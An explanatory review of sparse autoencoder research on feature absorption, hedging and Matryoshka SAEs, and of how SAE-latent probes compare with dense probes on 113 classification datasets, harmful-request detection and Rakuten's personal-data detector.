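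The latent mixes in the child because this lowers the average reconstruction error. A latent that points only along the parent fails to reconstruct the child in 5% of samples, for an average squared error of 0.05. Tilting it toward the child adds some error when the parent is alone but removes more when both are present. The average error is lowest, at about 0.038, when the latent includes 0.24 times as much of the child as of the parent. A stronger sparsity penalty doesn't help, because the child never occurs alone and the mixed latent fires no more often than a pure one would.

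To measure hedging on Gemma-2-2B, the same researchers added 64 latents to a trained SAE and continued training. If the old latents had contained parts of the features that the new latents learned, their decoder directions should move along those of the new latents. The old directions moved much more in SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer, but hedging was still present at 65,536. A narrower SAE therefore has less absorption but more hedging.

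*HiPACE* (2026) uses the word "absorption" for a different problem, in which an SAE keeps a shared direction such as "fruit" and drops what distinguishes apples from pears. If k specific features are active and each differs from the shared direction by a part of size α, dropping those parts adds kα² to the error but uses k − 1 fewer active latents. This lowers the total loss (error plus sparsity penalty) when the penalty per active latent is above α²k/(k − 1). A latent for S would lose no recall in this case, but a latent for "short" might not exist.

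### Consequences for selection

Splitting is fairly easy to repair. Selecting only one latent loses the recall the other would add, but selecting two or three recovers most of it.

Absorption is harder to repair because adding an absorbing latent restores only one word or a few variants of it. A latent that fired on 4 of the 2,000 tokens that start with S, and on no others, would have an AUC of 0.501 for S, so it would look useless if latents were ranked one at a time. For the letter N, where Chanin and colleagues found no splitting, no added latent raised F1 by as much as 0.01. Absorbing latents have a small positive cosine with the dense probe, typically 0.05–0.15, but searching for them this way requires training the probe first, and a user who only wants to detect the target could then use the probe itself.

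Hedging changes the directions that the latents learn. If an SAE is too narrow to have a latent for "short", its S latent may include some of that word's direction. The S latent would then fire more strongly on "short" than on other S words, and steering with it would also push the model toward the meaning of "short". Selecting more latents cannot supply a separate latent for "short", because the SAE never learned one.

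Absorption also limits how well latents can control the model's output. Chanin and colleagues tried to change the letter the model gave by setting the latent for the true letter to zero and the latent for another letter to its usual value. On layers 7–9, the best SAEs shifted much of the probability to the new letter, but the shift was complete for some words and absent for others. Edits worked better in SAEs with 16,000 latents than in those with 65,000, which is consistent with the higher absorption in wider SAEs.

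A latent can also relate to the first letter of the wrong token. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) found 114 latents near the end of Gemma-2-2B that raise or lower the scores of many tokens with the same first letter. These latents relate to the first letter of the next token, so selecting one by its effect on the output would not give a detector for the current token's first letter.

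### Matryoshka SAEs

Absorption raises the loss more in Matryoshka SAEs. Bussmann and colleagues trained one with 65,536 latents that also had to reconstruct each activation using only the first 2,048, 6,144, 14,336 and 30,720 latents. The loss is the sum of the five reconstruction errors. If the S latent is among the first 2,048 and the "short" latent comes later, the smallest reconstruction can't use the "short" latent. When the S latent doesn't fire on "short", that reconstruction lacks the S direction and its error rises.

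At an L0 of 40 on Gemma-2-2B, the Matryoshka SAE had an absorption rate of 0.05, compared with 0.49 for the BatchTopK SAE. It needed one latent per letter on average, while the BatchTopK SAE needed three. However, its reconstructions explained 70% of the variance, compared with 72% for the BatchTopK SAE, and training took about 50% longer. The gains on this target are large, but Matryoshka SAEs have had mixed results in recovering known features from synthetic data.

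Hedging is one possible reason for the mixed results, because the first 2,048 latents act as a narrow SAE. Hedging adds some of the child feature to the parent's encoder weights, while absorption subtracts it, so the two can partly cancel. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso therefore gave the smaller reconstructions less weight in the loss. When each reconstruction had about 0.75 times the weight of the next larger one, the SAE scored better on sparse probing and splitting than a standard Matryoshka SAE or an ordinary SAE, and absorption stayed low. They don't expect any single ratio to balance the two effects for every feature.

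### Masked regularization

In *Improving Robustness in Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization*, Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and colleagues (2026) changed the training text instead. They replaced each token with "..." with probability 0.3, ran the language model on the altered text, and trained the SAE on the resulting activations. They did this to try to break up patterns of features that occur together, so that the SAE would be less likely to merge them. They applied the method to Matryoshka SAEs with 4,096 latents on Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B. In the table, a higher absorption score means less absorption, and each cell gives the result without masking, then with it.

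| Model | L0 | Absorption score | Variance explained (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 20 | 86.1 → 88.5 | 72.2 → 71.3 |
| Pythia-160M | 40 | 91.6 → 93.5 | 77.4 → 76.9 |
| Pythia-160M | 80 | 94.7 → 96.4 | 82.3 → 82.4 |
| Pythia-160M | 160 | 97.4 → 98.0 | 87.8 → 88.8 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 20 | 90.8 → 94.6 | 53.5 → 53.1 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 40 | 97.4 → 98.8 | 59.0 → 59.4 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 80 | 99.0 → 97.3 | 64.5 → 64.8 |
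| Gemma-2-2B | 160 | 99.2 → 99.0 | 69.9 → 71.1 |

Masking helped most at an L0 of 20, where absorption was worst, and slightly increased absorption on Gemma at L0s of 80 and 160. It also made reconstruction somewhat worse at low L0. On Pythia at an L0 of 20, replacing half of the tokens raised the absorption score to 89.6 (higher means less absorption) but lowered the variance explained to 69.5%.

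It is not obvious why masking should help with first letters. Replacing the words around "short" changes its context, but "short" still starts with S, so the SAE can use one fewer active latent by absorbing the letter. The explanation better fits features that occur together because of context. The SAEs were also small, so the experiment doesn't show how well masking works at larger widths, where absorption is more severe.

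Narayanaswamy and colleagues also tested probes under distribution shift, where the test data differ from the training data. Across eight datasets at an L0 of 20, masking raised the mean AUC of probes on SAE latents by 1.48% on Pythia and 2.4% on Gemma. Dense probes on the raw activations still did better on both models.

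## 113 text classification datasets

Dense probes also did better than SAE latents in a much larger comparison. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested both on 113 datasets, each with a yes-or-no target. They hoped latents would help when labels were few or unreliable. A dense probe on Gemma-2-9B, a larger version of the Gemma model described above, has 3,584 weights to learn, and with a few dozen examples it can easily fit an accidental pattern. A probe on 16 latents has only 16 weights, and each latent should already represent something meaningful. The researchers did not expect latents to do better when labels were plentiful, because an SAE loses some of the information in the activations.

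### The mean-difference rule

Some targets were facts about the subject of the text, such as whether a historical figure was a politician or whether a place is in Manhattan. Others were properties of the text itself, such as whether it contained the phrase "living room", was grammatical, was spam, or was a front-page newspaper headline.

The main experiments used layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B and JumpReLU SAEs from Gemma Scope. Every probe read only the activation at the last token, by which point the model has processed the whole text. To choose latents, Kantamneni and colleagues scored each latent i by its mean difference:

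sᵢ = | mean of fᵢ(x) over positive examples − mean of fᵢ(x) over negative examples |

They then trained k-sparse probes on the highest-scoring latents, using k = 16 to make the probes easier to interpret and k = 128 to make them perform better.

The following made-up example has three latents, four positive examples and four negative ones.

| Latent | Values on positives | Values on negatives | Score | AUC |
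|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 2, 2, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1.5 − 0 = 1.5 | 0.875 |
| B | 12, 9, 2, 1 | 8, 5, 3, 0 | 6 − 4 = 2 | 0.625 |
| C | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 4, 4, 4, 0 | 0 − 3, so 3 | 0.125 |

With k = 1, the rule picks C. This is a good choice even though C fires only on negatives, because the probe can give it a negative weight, which raises its AUC from 0.125 to 0.875. Similarly, in a real dataset, the best single latent for predicting whether a historical figure was male responded to references to women.

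With k = 2, the rule adds B, although A separates the classes much better. B scores higher only because its values are larger. Cohen's d, a selection rule that divides the difference by the spread of the values, would rank A above B.

The mean-difference rule takes little compute, since it needs only two averages per latent, and it has become common in SAE evaluation. For example, *AbsTopK* (2025) and *Shaped SAEs* (2026), which both propose new kinds of SAE, apply it to latents averaged over all the tokens of a text. *Shaped SAEs* also uses the 113 datasets as a benchmark.

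Kantamneni and colleagues compared the SAE probes with five baseline methods that used the raw activations:

- Logistic regression is the dense probe described earlier.
- PCA regression first reduces the activations to the directions in which they vary most.
- K-nearest neighbours classifies a text by the labels of the most similar training texts.
- XGBoost combines many small decision trees.
- A multilayer perceptron is a small neural network.

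Logistic regression was the best baseline more often than any other.

### The quiver of arrows

With several SAE probes and 113 datasets, an SAE probe will sometimes get the best test score by luck. Kantamneni and Engels describe being misled this way in a blog post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* (2025). When they compared the best test scores, SAE probes seemed to win on some very noisy datasets. But when they had to choose a method before seeing the test data, they could not reliably tell which would do better.

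They therefore designed a test that they call the "quiver of arrows", in which each method is an arrow. It measures what someone who already uses the baselines would gain by adding SAE probes:

1. Train every baseline, pick the one with the highest AUC on validation data, and record its AUC on the test data.
2. Add the SAE probes to the set and repeat the procedure.
3. Subtract the first test AUC from the second.

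Suppose the best baseline has an AUC of 0.91 on the validation data and 0.90 on the test data. If an SAE probe has 0.92 on validation and 0.88 on test, the user switches to it and loses 0.02. If the SAE probe instead has 0.89 on validation and 0.93 on test, the user keeps the baseline because the probe's validation AUC is lower, so the gain is zero.

Adding several SAE probes at once makes it more likely that one will score best on validation data by luck and then do badly on the test data. Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge this disadvantage, but the best SAE probe still did worse than the best baseline when they compared the two directly.

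### Results in five conditions

| Condition | What they tested | Comparison | Effect of using SAE probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ample data | Up to 1,024 balanced training examples | Quiver | Slight loss |
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | Quiver | No average gain |
| Class imbalance | 5% to 95% positive examples | Quiver | No average gain |
| Label noise | 0% to 50% of labels flipped | One SAE probe against logistic regression | No average gain |
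| Distribution shift | 8 datasets with altered test texts | One SAE probe against logistic regression | Often worse |

With ample data, the procedure chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and average performance fell slightly. In the harder conditions it chose SAE probes for up to 40 datasets, so rare selection alone does not explain why they failed to help. The number was high with scarce data partly because most methods had a perfect validation score when there were only a few examples, and Kantamneni and colleagues broke ties in favour of SAE probes.

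The quiver needs validation data that resemble the test data, so it could not be used for label noise or distribution shift. The label noise experiment compared logistic regression with a single SAE probe that used 128 latents. The results for the first four conditions were similar on Llama-3.1-8B, although SAE probes did unusually well on a few datasets.

Two of the eight distribution-shift tests used harder versions of existing tests of grammar and logical entailment. Three translated texts containing a particular phrase into another language. The other three altered the names of historical figures or replaced the figures with cartoon characters. If latents represented the targets by meaning, they should have had an advantage on these tests, but logistic regression generally held up better.

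The settings of the SAE also affected the results:

- **Width** made almost no difference. Averaged over the other settings, narrower SAEs did very slightly better.
- **L0** mattered more, and SAEs with more active latents per token gave better probes. The later experiments therefore used the highest available L0 at widths of about 16,000, 131,000 and 1 million.
- **k** mattered on almost every dataset, with AUC generally rising as k went from 1 to 512. Some datasets showed a sharp jump at one value of k, but most improved gradually.

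Results improved gradually as k increased, which suggests that most targets were spread over many latents, each carrying a little of the relevant information. If one latent had captured a target fully, adding more would not have helped.

Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight types of SAE on Gemma-2-2B, from the original ReLU SAE of 2023 to the Matryoshka SAE of late 2024. Probing scores rose slightly with publication date, but the trend was not statistically significant. Reconstruction had improved over the same period, so Kantamneni and Engels concluded that reconstruction quality may be a poor guide to performance on practical tasks.

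### What the best latents responded to

Kantamneni and colleagues also had GPT-4o describe the best single latent for each dataset, based on the texts that activated it. Some of the descriptions matched the target. The best latent for predicting whether an athlete played basketball responded to basketball teams and players and had an AUC of 0.94. The best latent for fake news responded to conspiracy theories and secretive organisations and had an AUC of 0.97.

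Other latents predicted the label through a surface property. One latent had an AUC of about 0.99 on each of three news-topic datasets, and Kantamneni and colleagues concluded that it tracked text length. The best latent for headlines from the Obama presidency responded to strings of numbers, with an AUC of 0.78. GPT-4o's description of a latent could also be wrong. It described the best latent for places in Italy as responding to names of researchers, but the latent's AUC of 0.99 suggests that it responded to Italian things more generally.

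#### The "living room" latent

Latent 122774 tracked the English phrase "living room" more than the idea of a living room. Its description mentioned living rooms and parlours, and it matched the phrase closely in English texts, with an AUC of 0.99. When Kantamneni and colleagues translated the texts into French, the AUC fell to 0.64. They then translated the phrase itself into 15 languages. The latent was more active on the English phrase than on any translation, and did not fire on the French one at all.

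They also tested whether the probe had failed because it relied on irrelevant latents. They took the top eight latents, had one language model describe them, and had OpenAI's o1 rank the descriptions by relevance. Keeping only the most relevant latent raised the AUC by 0.024 on French and by 0.052 on the entailment task, but did not help on a third task, about politicians. These gains were small compared with the losses caused by the shift, so irrelevant latents were not the main problem. The descriptions also did not reliably identify the best latent. On French, the latent that o1 ranked last, described as being about laboratory equipment, had the highest AUC of the eight, 0.65.

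In this case, unlike the next two, the discovery was about the latent itself, so a baseline could not have produced an equivalent one. Logistic regression also scored about 1.00 on the English texts, but its weights alone would not have shown which wording it depended on.

A high AUC can be misleading. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) used the 113 tasks to compare ordinary neurons with the units of transcoders, which are sparse networks trained to predict a layer's output from its input. The neurons did as well or better in all eight comparisons, and the transcoders consistently won only on tasks about two-word phrases. Shabalin and Piotrowski then tested 1,500 such phrases. The selected neurons had a nearly perfect mean AUC of 0.988, but in the text that activated each selected unit most strongly, the transcoder unit fired on the right phrase in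 75.6% of cases and the neuron in almost none.

#### The punctuation latent

In another dataset, the target was whether ChatGPT or a person had written a text. Latent 105150 predicted this with an AUC of 0.82. Its automatic description mentioned statistics and measurements, but it fired mainly on full stops and other punctuation. Kantamneni and colleagues found that this worked because the AI texts more often ended in a full stop, while the human texts more often ended in a space. Probes that read only the last token are especially vulnerable to such patterns.

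A simple baseline, the dense logistic regression probe, gave the same result. Across more than 2.5 million tokens of ordinary text, most of the tokens it scored highest were punctuation. Its AUC on the dataset was 0.975, so it must also have used information other than punctuation.

#### The ungrammaticality latent

CoLA is a standard collection of English sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. Latent 369585, from the SAE with 1 million latents, fired on ungrammatical sentences and had an AUC of 0.76. Some of its apparent errors were errors in the labels. For example, it fired on "He will can go", which CoLA labels as grammatical.

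Kantamneni and colleagues estimated how many CoLA labels were wrong by having three language models judge 1,000 sentences and taking the majority vote. They also trained three classifiers on the original labels, using only this latent, 128 latents and the raw activations respectively. The majority vote differed from the CoLA label on 25% of the sentences. On those sentences, the single-latent classifier matched the vote most often and the raw-activation classifier least often.

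This result is weaker for the latent than it first appears, because all three classifiers were about equally accurate on the full set of corrected labels. The latent must therefore have done worse on the sentences whose labels the vote confirmed. Neither the vote nor the latent is always right. One of the five supposedly mislabelled sentences on which the latent fired most strongly was "Gilgamesh wanted to seduce Ishtar, and seduce Ishtar he did", which is unusual but correct English.

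The baseline again led to the same discovery. The sentences labeled "grammatical" that the dense probe most confidently classified as ungrammatical included clear errors such as "In front of them happen".

In the last two cases, the latents still made the problem easier to notice. Kantamneni and Engels say that existing tools, such as Neuronpedia's ready-made descriptions of latents, made the work considerably easier. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind also found spurious correlations quickly with SAE probes in their study of harmful requests. Latents may also reveal patterns that the baseline would miss. The top-scoring tokens mainly reflect the strongest influence on a dense probe, so the second or third strongest spurious pattern might not appear among them, whereas a k-sparse probe lists its latents separately.

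### Pooling across tokens

Earlier work had reported better results for latents, and much of the disagreement is about how to combine information from all the tokens in a text. In *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* (2024), Bricken, Marcus and colleagues trained classifiers to detect harmful requests about biological weapons. They took each latent's highest value anywhere in the prompt, which is called max-pooling, and did the same for each dimension of the raw activations. They present the results as preliminary.

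On synthetic prompts, the max-pooled latents did about as well as the raw activations or slightly better. On prompts written by people, results depended on the model and the pooling. In a small model, reading only the last token worked better than max-pooling, and in Claude 3 Sonnet the raw activations did slightly better than the latents. Bricken, Marcus and colleagues suggest that max-pooling may have led the classifier to overfit the synthetic data, because it gave the classifier about 100 times as many active latents per prompt.

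They also found that latents did better than raw activations under distribution shift. When they translated synthetic prompts into languages such as Korean and Hebrew, or encoded them in formats such as base64, classifiers had an AUC of 0.96 on the latents and 0.90 on the raw activations. This contrasts with the "living room" result, but the tasks were quite different. Here the classifier could use all the latents, its target was a broad subject rather than a two-word phrase, and the SAE's training data contained extra biology text.

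The latents also revealed a spurious correlation. Instructions about academic formatting were common in the harmless training prompts, so the classifier associated them with harmlessness. Adding similar instructions to harmful prompts made both the latent classifier and the raw-activation classifier misclassify those prompts as harmless.

Kantamneni and colleagues argue that max-pooling is a poor way to treat raw activations. A latent's highest value shows how strongly it fired anywhere in the text, but the highest value of a single raw activation dimension usually has no clear meaning. If two tokens have the activations (3, −1) and (−1, 3), max-pooling gives (3, 3), which points in a different direction from either. However, max-pooling improved the results for both raw activations and latents on the synthetic data of Bricken, Marcus and colleagues.

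As a stronger baseline, Kantamneni and colleagues trained an attention-pooled probe on the raw activations. It learns two vectors, q and v. For a text with activations x₁, x₂ and so on, its score is

score = Σₜ aₜ (v · xₜ), where aₜ = exp(q · xₜ) / Σₛ exp(q · xₛ)

The vector q determines how much weight each token gets, and v determines what counts as evidence for the target. Suppose a text has three tokens with q · x equal to 0, 0 and 4, and v · x equal to −1, −1 and 3. The third token gets about 96% of the weight, so the score is about 2.9. A simple average would be 0.33.

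They then counted how often SAE probes beat the baselines:

| SAE probes | Baselines | SAE win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | Last token | 2.2% |
| Max-pooled | Last token | 19.6% |
| Last token or pooled | Last token or attention-pooled | 8.7% |

In the last row, validation data was used to choose between the last-token and pooled versions of each method. So most of the apparent benefit of max-pooled latents came from comparing them with a baseline that used only one token. The counts behind these percentages are small. Kantamneni and colleagues say they sampled 60 datasets, but their full results list 46, and the three rates match 1, 9 and 4 datasets out of 46.

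The probes sometimes differed widely on a single dataset. For whether a place was in Manhattan, the last-token dense probe had an AUC of 0.78, the best SAE probe 0.81 and the attention-pooled probe 0.87. Where pooled latents scored higher than the attention-pooled probe, the margin tended to be narrow, such as 0.973 against 0.965 for entertainment news.

Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, reported a clearer advantage for latents. They used three Gemma 2 models and tasks such as detecting toxic text and attempts to bypass a model's safeguards. They summed each latent's values over all tokens, converted the sum to 1 if it was above 1 and to 0 otherwise, and trained a logistic regression on all the latents without selecting any. On toxic text in five languages, with different amounts of training data, this method had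 F1 scores of 0.85–0.90. A probe on the raw activations scored 0.80–0.85, and latents chosen by mean difference scored 0.75–0.80.

Their raw-activation baseline used only the last token, so it had less information than the latents. EleutherAI's *attention probes* suggests this mattered. On a collection that included many of Gallifant and colleagues' datasets, dense probes that averaged all tokens usually beat last-token probes. On another collection, which included phrase-detection tasks, last-token probes did better. Attention-pooled probes with a single q and v, like those of Kantamneni and colleagues, had mixed results against averaging, while probes with eight such pairs mostly beat it. A stronger baseline might therefore have reduced the SAE win rate further. But EleutherAI did not test SAE probes, so its results show only that the last-token baseline was weak on those datasets.

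Kantamneni and colleagues also replaced pooled latents with zeros and ones, which made their probes worse. They took the highest value of each latent rather than the sum and used 128 latents rather than all of them, so this was not an exact replication. Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that both groups studied pooling, so pooling alone cannot explain why they disagree. To find the cause, researchers would have to match the models, data, classifiers and method of selecting latents.

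In Gallifant and colleagues' own results, the best set of latents also depends on the measure. When they trained classifiers on one language and tested them on another, the full set of latents reached the highest scores, but latents chosen by mean difference had a higher average score and varied less. The latents did not transfer fully either, since classifiers trained on English lost 15–20% of their F1 on other languages.

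### One layer for every task

Kantamneni and colleagues used layer 20 for every dataset because the baselines performed best there on average. In a comment on the blog post, Demian Till argued that this was unfair to SAEs, because a model might represent a target with one or two features at layer 12 but only indirectly at layer 20. A dense probe at layer 20 could still combine hundreds of weakly related features, while a k-sparse probe could not. Till suggested adding probes from a range of layers to the quiver. A respondent agreed that using one layer favours the baselines somewhat, but expected the effect to be small.

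Till also argued that even a perfect SAE might lose this comparison. The model may not represent some targets linearly at any layer. For instance, it might not track whether the second half of a text follows logically from the first unless asked to. Other targets may be combinations of many simple features, so 16 or even 128 latents would be too few. On this view, a poor score is weak evidence that the SAE missed features the model has.

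Synthetic data can separate these explanations because every target is a single known feature. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained dense probes for the 4,096 most frequent features in their synthetic model. The probes had a mean F1 of 0.974, while the best SAE reached about 0.88. Neither the choice of layer nor the complexity of the target can explain this gap, though Till's points may still explain part of the gap on real text.

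Kantamneni and colleagues describe their study as one data point. They note that probing is only a proxy for usefulness, and that even the model's true features might give only a small advantage over a dense probe. They acknowledge that better ways of building SAE probes may exist, but argue that researchers should then put equal effort into the baselines. They also used test scores from the ordinary datasets to choose k and the SAEs for later experiments, a slight leak of test data. The results are most relevant to people who have labels and want a classifier. They provide much less evidence about exploring a model without a target in mind, where training a dense probe isn't possible.

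## Harmful requests and personal data in chat traffic

Operators of chat systems often want to flag messages automatically, such as requests for dangerous help or messages containing personal data. They can usually collect or write labelled examples, so the results on the 113 datasets suggest that they should train a dense probe instead of using SAEs. Studies of monitoring have had more varied results. At Google DeepMind, SAE latents did worse than a dense probe at detecting harmful requests. Rakuten, a Japanese technology company, adopted a latent-based detector of personal data because it worked better on real messages than probes on raw activations did.

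### A test of harmful intent

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues published the DeepMind study in March 2025. They reasoned that if SAEs would eventually help with ambitious goals such as detecting deception, they should already help with some simpler task that people care about. They chose harmful intent in a user's request as the prediction target. The label depended only on the request, so a harmful request was labeled harmful whether or not the model complied.

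The researchers trained probes on 4,046 prompts and used another 1,014 for validation. The harmful prompts came from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions. To make the task harder, they disguised some harmful requests and made some harmless prompts look harmful by placing harmful text inside innocent tasks. The shifted test set had 3,850 prompts from other collections, with kinds of alteration not used in training.

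The researchers expected sparse probes to do better than dense probes on the shifted test. Like Kantamneni and colleagues, they thought a dense probe would be more likely to pick up spurious patterns, while a few latents might capture only the relevant concepts, such as danger or violence.

The result was the opposite. On layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma-2-9B, the dense probe had an AUC of 1.0 on the training and validation prompts and 0.999 on the shifted test. No single latent separated even the training prompts well. A k-sparse probe with about 20 latents fitted the training prompts and was almost perfect on new prompts of the same kind, but did distinctly worse on the shifted test.

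Smith and colleagues got similar results whether they selected latents with the mean-difference rule or with an L1-penalised classifier like the one in the first-letter experiments. After the L1-penalised classifier had selected its latents, they retrained it on those latents without the penalty.

The SAE's training text mattered more. The original Gemma Scope SAEs were trained on ordinary documents, and fine-tuning them on conversations with the model closed about half the gap to the dense probe. The researchers also tried training SAEs from scratch on chat data, resetting some latents before fine-tuning, and adding the probe's prompts to the fine-tuning data, but none of these made a clear further difference.

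### A probe on the reconstruction

A sparse probe can fail because the SAE lost the information or because the probe uses too few latents. To separate these causes, Smith and colleagues trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction x̂ instead of the original activation x. The decoder formula shows what such a probe can use:

w · x̂ + b = (w · c + b) + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) (w · dᵢ)

This is a linear probe on the latents, with weight w · dᵢ on latent i. It can use every latent, so if it performs poorly, the cause can't be a selection rule that missed useful ones. For the same weights w, its score differs from the dense probe's by w · (x − x̂), where x − x̂ is the part of the activation that the SAE failed to reconstruct.

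The table shows how much lower the AUC was with reconstructions than with the original activations.

| SAE | Training prompts | New prompts, same distribution | Shifted test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Gemma Scope | 0.0009 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| Fine-tuned on chat | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

On familiar kinds of prompt, the probe on reconstructions did almost as well as the dense probe. On the shifted test, its AUC was about 0.95, compared with 0.999 for the dense probe. This means it put about one positive-negative pair in 20 in the wrong order, compared with about one in 1,000. Fine-tuning closed less than a fifth of this gap, although it had closed about half the gap for sparse probes. It seems to have done more to gather the target into fewer latents than to restore missing information.

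Each probe was trained on its own inputs, so the probe on reconstructions may have learned a pattern that worked in training but failed under the shift, even if the reconstructions still contained a better one.

### Four explanations

Smith and colleagues give four possible reasons for the failure of the sparse probes:

- Harmful intent may not be a simple function of a few concepts in the model, the possibility that Till raised for other targets.
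- It may be a simple function of a few concepts, but the SAE may not have learned those concepts cleanly.
- The SAE may have no latents at all for some of the necessary directions.
- The SAE may represent spurious patterns just as well as relevant ones, so a sparse probe has no reason to prefer the relevant ones.

The researchers guess that several of these explanations are true. Unclean or missing latents would be reasons to train better SAEs. If harmful intent is not a simple function of the model's concepts, the problem is deeper, because people want to monitor for such things whether or not the model has a neat concept for them. The researchers also considered that the target might be vague, since it depends on the labelers' values, but then it would be surprising that a dense probe transferred so well.

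The loss on reconstructions is most consistent with missing directions. Unclean latents are also a plausible explanation, since the first-letter experiments found latents that miss some cases of a much simpler target.

A commenter on the study also suggested that the model may have its own concept that is close to harmful intent but differs from the labels in some cases. A latent for that concept would describe the model correctly but classify requests imperfectly. The commenter proposed using latents to predict whether the model will refuse a request, because the model's own concept should matter more there than the labeller's.

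### Shortcuts between datasets

The SAE did help the DeepMind team find a flaw in its data. In an early version, one of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless prompts seemed to fire on question marks. The researchers then noticed that some of the harmless prompts, which came from Alpaca, contained questions, while the harmful prompts were all instructions. Like the punctuation latent in the ChatGPT dataset, this one predicted the label without being related to the target. The two sets of prompts also differed in other formatting, such as whether they ended in a bracket.

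Smith and colleagues removed these differences before running the main experiments. This probably helped the dense probe too, because it would have learned the same shortcuts. The published comparison therefore doesn't reflect the SAE's most useful contribution. They point out that an SAE for one model could also help clean the training data for a probe on another, because the flaw was in the data rather than the model.

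In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) measured how common such shortcuts are. He combined 18 datasets containing about 105,000 prompts in total, 47% of them malicious. The malicious prompts included harmful requests, attempts to bypass safeguards, and instructions hidden in outside material such as emails. Many of the datasets were entirely malicious or entirely benign, so anything that identified the dataset also revealed the label.

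He compared two ways of testing a probe. Ordinary cross-validation holds back some prompts from every dataset. Leave-one-dataset-out testing trains the probe on all datasets but one and tests it on the remaining one. On Llama-3.1-8B, a dense probe had an AUC of 0.996 under cross-validation and 0.912 on unseen datasets. It caught only 43% of the HarmBench prompts when HarmBench was left out of training, so the near-perfect DeepMind result doesn't mean dense probes have solved the detection of harmful requests.

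A probe on SAE latents did worse, with an AUC of 0.838 on unseen datasets. One dataset, made up mostly of hidden instructions, accounts for almost three quarters of the difference in overall accuracy. The probe on raw activations was right on 63% of its prompts and the probe on latents on 26%. On nine of the 17 test sets, the latents were slightly or clearly more accurate. (Fomin merged two of the 18 datasets for testing.)

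To find shortcut latents, Fomin defined a retention score. For each latent, he compared its weight in a classifier trained on all the datasets with its weight after leaving one out:

retention of latent j = minimum over datasets i of (weight of j without dataset i) / (weight of j with all datasets)

A latent whose weight is 2.0 with all the data, 1.9 without one dataset and 0.06 without a second has a retention of 0.03. Its value as evidence comes almost entirely from the second dataset. A negative retention means the weight changes sign when some dataset is removed.

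Fomin counted 14 (28%) of the 50 latents with the largest weights on Llama as shortcuts because their retention was 0.5 or less. On Gemma-3-27B, the share was 44%. The share depends on the cutoff, and on Llama it ranges from 14% with a cutoff of 0.3 to 56% with a cutoff of 0.7. Six of the 14 shortcuts on Llama fired at least 1.5 times as often on malicious prompts as on benign ones, so a rule that only compared firing rates would have kept them.

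These results support the idea that SAEs represent spurious patterns well. A classifier identified a prompt's source dataset with 96.6% accuracy using latents and 86.4% using raw activations from the same layer. However, zeroing the 14 shortcut latents lowered the AUC by only about 0.001, because other latents carried the same information.

### Whether sparsity is a fair test

After the DeepMind study appeared, the interpretability researcher Samuel Marks objected that it tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few sensible concepts, which may be false for reasons unrelated to SAEs. Even if an SAE split activations perfectly into concepts that people understand, he wrote, sparse probes on its latents might not transfer better than dense probes.

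Neel Nanda, a co-author of the study, answered that harmful intent is a target people care about, so a failure there counts against SAEs if they are meant to be practically useful. He would have accepted a small deficit, but he took the size of the gap as a sign that the SAE had not found the right concepts. He also stressed that this experiment was only one reason the team gave SAE research lower priority. SAEs had failed at several other practical tasks, researchers had found problems such as absorption and missing features, and the few successes seemed niche or contrived.

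Marks accepted many of these points but thought some of them should lower expectations for interpretability as a whole. He does not count a dense probe as interpretability if someone uses it only as a classifier and never examines its direction. The probe's success then shows that the task did not need interpretability.

Marks proposed a different test, in which people examine what the latents respond to and choose which ones the classifier may use. He and his colleagues had used this method to stop a classifier of professions from relying on gender. He expects it to matter most where no available labels can separate the target from an unwanted pattern. Another participant doubted that such cases would arise often if researchers put as much effort into collecting data as into interpretability.

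Marks's objection is convincing for the sparse probes but doesn't apply to the probe on reconstructions, which could use every latent and still lost 0.048 of AUC. That loss is evidence about the SAE itself. Choosing latents by meaning gave only small gains under distribution shift when Kantamneni and colleagues kept just the latent whose description a language model ranked as most relevant. Fomin removed shortcuts with almost no effect, but he identified them by a statistic and not by reading them. Neither experiment had a person choose among all the latents, so Marks's proposal remains largely untested on harmful requests.

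### Rakuten's detector of personal data

The clearest success for latents comes from Goodfire, which has a commercial interest in the result because it sells interpretability work. Its *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025) describes a detector the company built for Rakuten's AI agents. The detector labels each token of a user's message as part of a name, address, phone number or email address, or as none of these. Rakuten wanted to filter out personal data before processing the messages further, so missing an item was worse than flagging a harmless word.

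Goodfire could not train on real messages for privacy reasons, so it trained on text written by language models and tested on real messages in English and Japanese. The real messages varied more in format and length than the training text and had a different mix of personal data.

The detector uses the activations of Llama-3.1-8B, which runs alongside the larger model that answers the user. Goodfire trained an SAE with 32,768 latents on layer 12 of Llama-3.1-8B, using English and Japanese web text. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, received all the latents and learned which ones to use, without a separate selection rule.

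Goodfire compared this detector with several alternatives:

- XGBoost, another method based on decision trees, performed best among the simple classifiers on raw activations.
- Attention probes used either raw activations or latents.
- DeBERTa, a much smaller language model, learned the task through fine-tuning.
- Large language models received a written description of the task and gave their answers as text.

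The random forest on latents found more of the personal data than any other probe. Its advantage was largest on the real messages, where the raw-activation probes lost much more of their performance than it did. It tied with DeBERTa when a detection had to cover the exact tokens, but DeBERTa did better when covering half of an item was enough.

Goodfire reports an F1 of 96% for the detector, against 51% for prompting the same Llama model. This shows the value of reading activations, but not of the SAE, because the baseline is prompting rather than a probe on raw activations. The reported savings of 10 to 500 times over prompting larger models don't show the SAE's value either, since a probe on raw activations would cost about as little to run.

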